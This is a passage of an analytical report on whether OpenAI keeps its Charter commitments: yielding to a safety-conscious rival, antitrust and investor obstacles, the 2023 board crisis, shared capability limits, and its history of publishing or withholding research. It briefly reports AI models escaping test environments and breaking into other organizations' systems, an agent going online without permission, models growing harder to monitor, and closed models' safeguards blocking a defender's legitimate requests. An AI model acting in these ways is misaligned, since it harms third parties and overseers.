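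OpenAI could reply that someone has to make the first judgment and that it can ask outsiders to check that judgment. It previously agreed with Microsoft to have an independent panel verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. That panel would have judged OpenAI's own systems, but a panel on this commitment would also have to judge a rival's values, which are much harder to test.

The trigger is easier to avoid because AGI has no agreed definition. In 2023 OpenAI described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", while the Charter's definition is about economically valuable work. A system might do most office jobs well but still be worse than people at learning something new. Its developer could be very close to AGI by the Charter's definition but might be years away by the 2023 description. A company that did not want to stop competing could choose whichever definition put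 its rival further from AGI.

The suggested trigger reduces this problem somewhat, because it relies on a forecast and doesn't require anyone to identify the exact day AGI arrives. Forecasters who disagree about what counts as AGI may still agree that a laboratory will probably build it within two years. OpenAI could also replace the word "AGI" with something it can measure, such as the share of AI research that a system can do without help.

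### When several rivals are level

The promise works best when there is one leader and one close follower. In the earlier example, the leading team needed six months to finish its controls, OpenAI was two months behind, and a third laboratory was nine months behind. If the third laboratory were only three months behind, the leader would have three months rather than two if OpenAI stopped competing. OpenAI would have given up its own chance of winning, and the leader would still have time for only half of the safety work.

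Assisting another project could even make a close race worse. If OpenAI gave its computers and staff to one of two evenly matched rivals, the other would face a much stronger opponent and might cut corners to keep up. Persuading both rivals to join the same project would do more good, but that would require an agreement across the whole industry, which no single company can promise to deliver.

Every laboratory could make the same promise, but they would then need a rule for deciding which one yields. If two laboratories were level and each had promised to stop and help once the other was clearly ahead, neither would have to stop. A promise by one company is still better than nothing, though in Gan's example of three racing laboratories, restraint by one lowered the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 57%.

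### Competition law

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade and mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A company is generally free to leave a market on its own, so OpenAI could probably stop its own work on AGI without breaking these rules. The legal danger comes from the agreements it expects to negotiate with the other project. If one leading AI company agreed with another to stop competing, regulators would have an obvious reason to object.

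A safety motive might not be a sufficient antitrust defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might design unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. OpenAI's reason for giving way would also rest on the idea that competition makes a product dangerous.

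Altman wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start reassuring the public about safety, and he welcomed ideas like independent auditors. That is plausible for audits and shared safety methods, which do not require anyone to leave the market. But it leaves open whether OpenAI could legally merge with a rival or agree to stop training models. A government worried enough about AGI could approve such a deal or change the law, but OpenAI would have to ask early, because a year-long approval process would use up half of the suggested two-year period.

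### Investors

Investors would probably resist too, because OpenAI is worth much more if people expect it to build AGI. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, so a decision that halved its value would cost shareholders $426 billion. The nonprofit would lose about $95 billion of that if its stake was about 22%, so even though it has a duty to humanity, it would have a financial reason to keep competing.

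OpenAI had an answer to this objection in 2023, when it wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the nonprofit could cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. It listed this power with the cap on returns and the promise to assist other projects, as parts of a structure meant to give OpenAI the right incentives. OpenAI has since removed the cap, and investors now hold ordinary shares.

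A merger would reduce the financial loss, because OpenAI's investors could receive shares in the combined company. They might be better off owning 40% of a project likely to build AGI than all of one likely to lose. But competition authorities would examine a merger more closely than any other arrangement. The law would probably allow a simple withdrawal, though the owners would find it harder to accept. Bostrom's proposal that laboratories buy stock in one another would reduce this problem if they did it years in advance, before anyone knew which of them would need to give way.

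### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI's directors have at least once considered combining with a rival. After firing Altman in November 2023, they approached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded two years earlier. The Information's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* (2023), citing one person with direct knowledge, reported that the directors raised a possible merger as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Amodei quickly turned down the job. It was not clear whether the merger proposal led to serious talks.

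Sutskever, then a director, gave more detail in his deposition two years later. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that Sutskever described Anthropic's first reaction as "excitement". According to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, he testified that the idea collapsed because of "practical obstacles", which the institute guesses involved the two companies' agreements with their investors.

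The directors disagree about who wanted the merger. Sutskever testified that the others were much more supportive than he was, and that Helen Toner had suggested it. Toner replied publicly that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and did not remember the directors other than Sutskever supporting a merger. At the 2026 trial she testified that the board had discussed both a merger and Amodei's appointment. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, quotes her as calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", but mentions both ideas just before the quotation, so Toner may have meant either.

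The directors were not acting on the Charter's commitment. They were looking for a new chief executive during a crisis and had not concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI. But the episode does show how hard it would be to carry out the commitment in a hurry. Although Anthropic was initially interested, practical obstacles ended the discussion within days.

It also exposed a disagreement about the mission. At a meeting during the same crisis, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission. He told the lawyers that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

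Toner's position has some support in the Charter. If OpenAI can fulfill its mission by helping others build AGI safely, its own survival can't be essential to the mission. But destroying the company would not by itself help anyone, and its staff might scatter to careless competitors. The Charter commits OpenAI to assist the other project as well as stop competing with it, so OpenAI would need to keep enough of its organization together to be useful.

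Later that week the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman, as Sutskever confirmed in his testimony. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not make the decision last. A board that decided to stop competing with a rival and assist it would face the same difficulty, since it would need the cooperation of executives and researchers who had spent years trying to win.

### Whether the conditions are met now

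By late 2026 OpenAI's leaders believed AGI was very near. Not For Private Gain cites an August interview in which Altman predicted that before 2027 OpenAI would be running something internally that he considered AGI. If he was right, any rival with equally capable models was probably close too.

Anthropic has such models. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equaled about four months of progress. But eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

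These scores cover only released models, and either company could be ahead with an unreleased one. They also measure performance on tests, not the odds of building AGI. OpenAI's plans are another clue, since it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, well within two years of December 2026. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and research is only one kind of work, but a system that could do AI research by itself might soon help its developer automate much of the rest.

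So Anthropic plausibly has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. It is much less clear that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, as the natural reading of "before we do" requires. If the phrase only means that a rival must come close before OpenAI finishes, the near tie does not rule Anthropic out, and OpenAI should already be considering whether Anthropic meets the other conditions.

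The evidence on whether Anthropic is safety-conscious is mixed. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. But Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models, like Meta's, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after someone accidentally left them in an environment that did not isolate them.

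OpenAI's record is no better. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realize its models were responsible. Not For Private Gain considers this the most serious of the incidents. A rival that has had a few failures could therefore still be at least as careful as OpenAI, though nobody outside the two companies can compare them properly.

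Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still stands by the commitment, and to describe what it has done to prepare. It does not ask OpenAI to yield to Anthropic or anyone else. There is some reason to seek confirmation, because Altman's April 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside, as index.vn's *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September. Preparation would be useful even if no rival qualified yet, because a plan for choosing judges, sharing secrets and paying investors would take months to negotiate.

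On the natural reading, OpenAI can also keep the commitment from ever applying by staying level with its best rival. Each time Anthropic moves ahead, OpenAI can release a stronger model to catch up. OpenAI would not be breaking the commitment, but it would be in the close race that the commitment was supposed to prevent.

### Limits for every laboratory

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a different way to slow the race, which was to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. They also wrote that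 every frontier laboratory should be willing to forgo superintelligence rather than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, he wrote that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more, and that the details of the idea would matter a lot. He had shown some interest in shared restraint before. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that the most advanced ones might eventually agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

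The Charter's commitment applies only to OpenAI, while the new limits would apply to every leading laboratory. Under the Charter, OpenAI would help one project finish first, whereas in the 2026 proposal it wants many companies to succeed and rejects a race with a single winner. A careful laboratory would no longer need to drop out to reduce the danger, because its rivals would have to be careful too. As a reason for wanting shared limits, OpenAI cites its own decision in September 2026 to pause training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

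The earlier example shows why shared limits are attractive. Suppose a shared limit lowers the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%, as yielding did, but leaves OpenAI with an even chance of finishing first. Suppose also that if OpenAI secretly breaks the limit while its rival obeys it, OpenAI's chance of finishing first rises to 90% and the risk of disaster is 15%.

| What happens | Worth to OpenAI if *v* is 0.5 | Worth to OpenAI if *v* is 0.9 |
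|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI yields | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Both keep to the limit | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI alone breaks the limit | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Keeping to the limit is better for OpenAI than racing, whatever it thinks of its rival. It is also better than yielding, unless OpenAI values the rival's success as much as its own. OpenAI can therefore agree to a limit without first deciding whether the other laboratory is value-aligned. But it gains by cheating if *v* is below about 0.86, and its rival has the same incentive, so laboratories that distrust each other's values would need inspections and penalties.

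OpenAI has not explained how these limits would work. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments would have. Competition law could also be a problem, since an agreement among companies to hold back their products might look like a cartel, whereas a limit set by governments would not.

The laboratories would also have to agree on a measure. OpenAI favors using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the number. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own private code, so outsiders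 cannot check them.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor a model, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. That question is narrower than whether a whole project is safety-conscious, and probably easier to test.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A lab could then make its models much more capable while staying within a limit based on how well they predict text.

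Kaplan's objections are about the measure, and his offer to collaborate suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could find a better one. If they did, and other laboratories joined them, no project would be likely to approach AGI far ahead of the rest, and OpenAI would have no clear leader to assist. The Charter's commitment would matter again if one laboratory broke away. But a laboratory that ignored a shared safety limit would be hard to call safety-conscious, so OpenAI would not be obliged to stop competing with it.

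## The commitment on publishing, and how open OpenAI has been

In the Charter's last commitment, OpenAI promises to provide "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". In 2018 this included publishing most of its AI research, but OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

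OpenAI committed only to providing public goods. The rest is a forecast, and it gives no date or level of capability at which OpenAI would publish less. OpenAI could publish only safety research and still keep its word. On a strict reading, OpenAI did not promise to share more safety research, though most readers would expect it to.

In 2015 the founders promised to encourage publication, and Altman said that OpenAI's work would be open source. In the Charter, OpenAI says it expects to publish less over time, which is close to Bostrom's view.

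OpenAI gives only safety and security as its reasons for publishing less, but commercial advantage and recruitment also affected its later decisions. In 2016, Sutskever had privately given recruitment as his reason for openness.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first cited the clause ten months after publishing it, in *Better language models and their implications* (February 14, 2019), which announced GPT-2. GPT-2 was a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It could write a page or more of coherent text, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

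OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but kept back the large model, the training code and the data. It feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew other groups could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the implications.

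In May it decided to release larger versions one at a time.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version released | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | The full model might produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August 20 | 774 million | Outside partners had begun studying the risks |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | It was only slightly more convincing, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

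The partners found some reason for concern. OpenAI reported in August that in a test by Cornell researchers, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Someone had picked out some of GPT-2's better samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further on extremist writing and showed that it could then produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

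OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered that rate too low for the detector to be used without other evidence. Suppose that 1% of a million articles are machine-written, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 9,500 machine-written articles and 49,500 human-written ones, so about five in six of the articles it flags were written by people. The nine months of staged release produced useful research but no dependable defense.

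By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases, though it admitted that it could not know about every threat. It was also reassured that readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. The May version, however, had scored only 6.07. A developer that compares each model only with the one before could end up releasing a dangerous model through a series of small steps.

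Withholding the model delayed others only briefly. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Two days after OpenAI's August release, two researchers from Brown University published their own full-size copy. OpenAI had more success persuading others to be careful, since Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI also held back their largest models.

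Outsiders disagreed about the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that AI research could continue sustainably only if developers considered how people would misuse their models. EFF, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI had handled the announcement badly, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, because OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Others suspected a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discussed that charge and set out a case for release.

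Safety is still the best explanation for why OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and eventually gave the whole model away, although it announced its capped-profit company a month after the first post. Recruitment was also a reason. OpenAI ended both the February and November posts by inviting readers to apply for jobs, so it was now using its caution to attract staff, as it had once used its openness.

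### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described its design and training in a detailed paper but never released the weights. Instead, it sold access through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's replies.

When OpenAI announced its API in June 2020, it wrote that selling access would help pay for its research, that few organizations could run such a large model themselves, and that an API would make it easier to stop misuse. A company that cared only about money would have kept the weights, as would one that cared only about misuse, so it is hard to tell from the decision alone which reason mattered more. The second reason is weaker, because some universities and companies did have the computers to run the model. OpenAI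 could still use the paper for recruitment, since it gave its 31 authors public credit for the work.

OpenAI published even less about GPT-4. Its technical report of March 2023 gave the model's test scores but left out its size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as the reason. Earlier that year, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI had written that it was important to share information about progress with the public.

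Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was, for the moment, the more important reason, though he expected safety to become more important later. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to open-source AI if it would one day be extremely powerful. OpenAI also had less need of openness to recruit researchers, since it could now offer them high pay, huge computers and a famous product.

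Competition is not one of the Charter's reasons for publishing less. OpenAI could use Bostrom's argument to reply that a laboratory needs a lead before it can take the time to be careful. It spent about eight months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4, and asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race. But a lead also helps a company sell its product, and OpenAI did not explain which of the omitted details would have been dangerous to publish.

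### The open-weight models of 2025 and what followed

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) introduced them the same day. The two models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, although it had released the weights of some specialized models in between, such as the speech recognizer Whisper.

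The timing suggests a commercial motive. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open model that could reason step by step, only four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. Nvidia's shares fell almost 20% a few days later, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. At the end of that month, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new strategy was not its highest priority.

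Altman postponed the release in July for more safety tests, because releasing the weights would be irreversible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of a skilled attacker. They trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. The altered model was slightly better than existing open models at some biology tasks. This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2, because the researchers tried to cause the problem instead of waiting for reports of it. It can't rule out better retraining methods that someone might invent later.

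OpenAI has since been more reserved about open weights. Its list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes no open-weight language model, and gpt-oss is its only entry in a timeline of key open-weight models in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026). OpenAI did sign the July 2026 letter defending open weights, but a day after the first companies, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. OpenAI has to sell its models at a profit to justify its valuation, according to the same article.

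Open weights are also less than the founders originally seemed to offer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Someone with only the weights can't fully reconstruct how the developer made the model.

OpenAI still releases its strongest models in stages, but each stage now widens who may use them. In June 2026 it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, then launched it publicly the following month, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Wu's *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to selected business customers on September 3 and planned to admit other subscribers within days. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious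 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers had access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities at first.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, after which anyone could download the full model. Even in the last stage of Astra's release, customers get only a service that OpenAI can withdraw. This makes misuse easier to stop and also protects OpenAI's income. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, though he credits it with leading OpenAI to release models gradually.

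### Whether OpenAI shares more safety research

OpenAI has published a lot of safety work. With GPT-2, it released its detector along with a description of the model's known problems and about 250,000 text samples from each version and setting for researchers to study. It now usually publishes a "system card" describing the safety tests it ran on a new model.

OpenAI has been unusually open in letting a competitor publish the results of safety tests on its models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models to find problems their own tests might have missed, and both published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to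 misuse.

OpenAI has also disclosed some embarrassing failures. In August 2026 it published a report on the Hugging Face break-in and admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In November it published years of perplexity figures for its base models. It has also agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197*.

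OpenAI has also failed to be open at times. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. GPT-4.1 was one of the models that Anthropic later found easier to misuse. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's full written reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. This denied outside researchers a useful way to check how the model reached its answers.

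OpenAI has also sometimes been slow to disclose incidents. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized the company for taking too long to report a June 2026 intrusion into a public health portal, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. But when an agent went online without permission on September 20, OpenAI disclosed it within five days.

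OpenAI almost certainly publishes more safety research than it did in 2018, when it was much smaller and had few products to test. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it shares a larger part of what it knows, because they can't see the studies it keeps private. It also has reasons besides the Charter to publish this work. Safety reports can reassure governments, customers and future shareholders, and safety researchers, like other researchers, want credit for their results.

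The Charter's separation of safety research from other research is also difficult in practice. In 2023 OpenAI called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately. Its researchers had helped develop a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, partly to make AI follow human intentions, and the same method made ChatGPT much more useful. Publishing it helped rivals make their products more useful as well as better behaved, so a company can have a commercial reason to withhold even safety work.

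### Withholding the cryptography findings

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

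They did publish a warning. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics but pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for encryption that quantum computers should be unable to break. They urged everyone to adopt those standards faster. The US National Security Agency gave similar advice that week to organizations that run national security systems, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*.

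This is close to what OpenAI predicted in the Charter. An attacker could use a published method immediately, while organizations need months or years to replace their encryption. Neither company has an obvious commercial reason to hide the method, although the announcement advertises what their models can do. Secrecy probably hurts recruitment, since mathematicians like to put their names on important discoveries.

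Anthropic had made a different choice in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed new signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was an ideal time for AI to become good at such work, because the world was still choosing its new standards. The two cases suggest that it is sensible to publish an attack while people can still avoid the flawed system, and to delay if they already depend on it.

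Still, withholding the findings prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses are, and without the dates they can't check whether the companies reported them promptly. For now, almost nobody outside two companies and one government has this information about the security of everyone's communications.

### Whether secrecy has preserved a lead

This kind of secrecy is useful only while others cannot make the same discovery. Mowshowitz wrote that some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead.

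The best public estimates put that lead at a few months. For *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of open-weight models and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

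Most other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for leading Chinese models, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (figures reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). Public tests may overstate how capable open models are. In May, Ihle (2026) found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily.

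A shorter gap in time can still be a large gap in ability. The four-month gap that Epoch AI found corresponded to 8 points on its capabilities index. At the longer-term rate of about 14 points a year, the best models would have needed almost seven months to gain as much. The gap may also grow again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how restricted access to chips and new defenses against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

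It is hard to know how much of this lead comes from not publishing. Chips and money also matter, and rivals can use distillation to learn from a model's answers even if its developer has published nothing about it. The more widely OpenAI sells access, the more answers rivals can collect, so its plan to spread the benefits of AI partly undermines its secrecy.

The lead over open models would not be long enough for the pause in Bostrom's example. If a developer needed six months to finish its controls, an open model would reach its current level in about three, by Raschka's measure. Closed competitors would catch up even sooner, since OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level in November 2026. Keeping its methods secret has not given OpenAI a lead over its most important rival. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the real lead over open models could be longer.

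A few months can still help defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing their vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done earlier. If open models took 93 days to match the best public models of early December, they would catch up in early March, nearly four months before the end of that period. Open models that match them on general tests would not necessarily be able to find the same weaknesses, especially since the companies used unreleased models. But organizations that start later than OpenAI and Anthropic may still depend on the old encryption when someone else finds those weaknesses.

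Closed models can also leave defenders without help. When Hugging Face was responding to a cyberattack, it tried to use closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. According to @IT, it used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu instead.

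## What has bound OpenAI to the Charter since 2019

OpenAI wrote the Charter by itself and could have rewritten it at any time. This mattered less in April 2018 than it did later, because OpenAI was then a charity with no shareholders, and its directors already had a legal duty to pursue its charitable purpose. Once OpenAI took investors' money in 2019, somebody would eventually want it to put profit first, so the Charter needed legal backing.

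### The agreements of 2019

When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, it wrote that the company's main duty was to advance the Charter's aims. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty "always comes first", even if it cost them some or all of their financial stake. OpenAI also advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had the final say over what it built and sold.

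These agreements mainly protected the board. In an ordinary company, shareholders may sue directors who give up a profitable product. If OpenAI's directors had shelved a model because it might concentrate power, investors would have had little ground for complaint, since they had accepted that risk in writing. But the agreements gave outsiders no clear way to make the directors follow the Charter.

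State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States. Two of them had authority over OpenAI because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California. The Charter names nobody to speak for humanity, but in Delaware the attorney general, whom the state's voters elect, represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

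### The board crisis of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details. By the following Tuesday night he had a deal to return, and three of the four were leaving the board.

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman without permission from investors, employees or Microsoft. Some investors considered suing them, according to a Reuters report that Not For Private Gain cites, but no court overruled the decision. The staff did more to reverse it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. If they had all left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed the letter.

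In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman expected the threat to leave to lose its force once OpenAI was on track to AGI, but in 2023 the staff used it successfully against the board. Employees had agreed that the Charter came before their shares, but no agreement could make them keep working for directors they opposed. Many also hoped to sell some shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

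The episode is a flawed test of the Charter because the directors did not cite it when they dismissed Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The staff therefore never had to choose openly between the Charter and their shares. More of them might support a board that could show them a specific danger.

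### The plan to separate the nonprofit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation but have no more say than any other minority shareholder.

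The directors of a public benefit corporation weigh its public purpose against shareholders' interests, and they can decide in favor of shareholders. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI had not even promised that its mission would be that public purpose, and its proposal did not mention the Charter.

The attorneys general supervise charities, so they would have lost nearly all their authority over the business, leaving enforcement to shareholders. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose only if they own at least 2% of it, or $2 million worth of shares if it trades on a stock exchange. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, 2% was worth about $17 billion, and people who have invested that much in a company rarely sue to make it earn less.

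Former employees, advocacy groups and Musk opposed the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of a possible conversion came out, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed itself and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Jennings's office says OpenAI did this after "engagement and prompting" from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI (2025) gave a milder account in a letter to Bonta ten days after the announcement, writing that the directors had decided after serious deliberation and talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general.

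OpenAI may have had another reason. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover by Musk, who had just led a $97.4 billion bid for control. Such rights protect the nonprofit's directors from all investors, but they protect the mission only if the directors care about it.

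### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware each negotiated conditions and then agreed not to object to OpenAI's revised plan, and neither took the company to court. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, sets out that state's conditions. Delaware issued its own statement the next day, with mostly the same terms.

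The California text says the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This is weaker than a requirement to "adopt" the Charter, which is how OpenAI's critics often describe it. A company that posted the Charter and then ignored it would meet the requirement to publish it but arguably violate the clause about using its principles. Delaware's summary is firmer because it lists the PBC's use of the Charter's principles among OpenAI's commitments. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got", so Delaware seems to expect the PBC to do more than publish it.

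When the PBC's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They can weigh the two against each other on other matters, such as prices or lobbying.

Where the directors draw the line between safety and business questions could determine whether OpenAI ever stops competing with a careful rival. OpenAI made that promise in the "Long-term safety" section of the Charter, citing the danger of a rushed race. If the directors treated keeping it as a safety question, they would have to ignore the hundreds of billions of dollars that shareholders might lose, but they could consider those losses if they treated it as a business question. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never publicly explained which issues it counts as safety and security issues.

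The "mission" in this rule also differs slightly from the one in the nonprofit's tax filings, which no longer includes the word "safely". California's agreement refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Delaware describes the nonprofit's mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The change in the tax filings therefore probably affects the directors' duties less than the headlines suggested.

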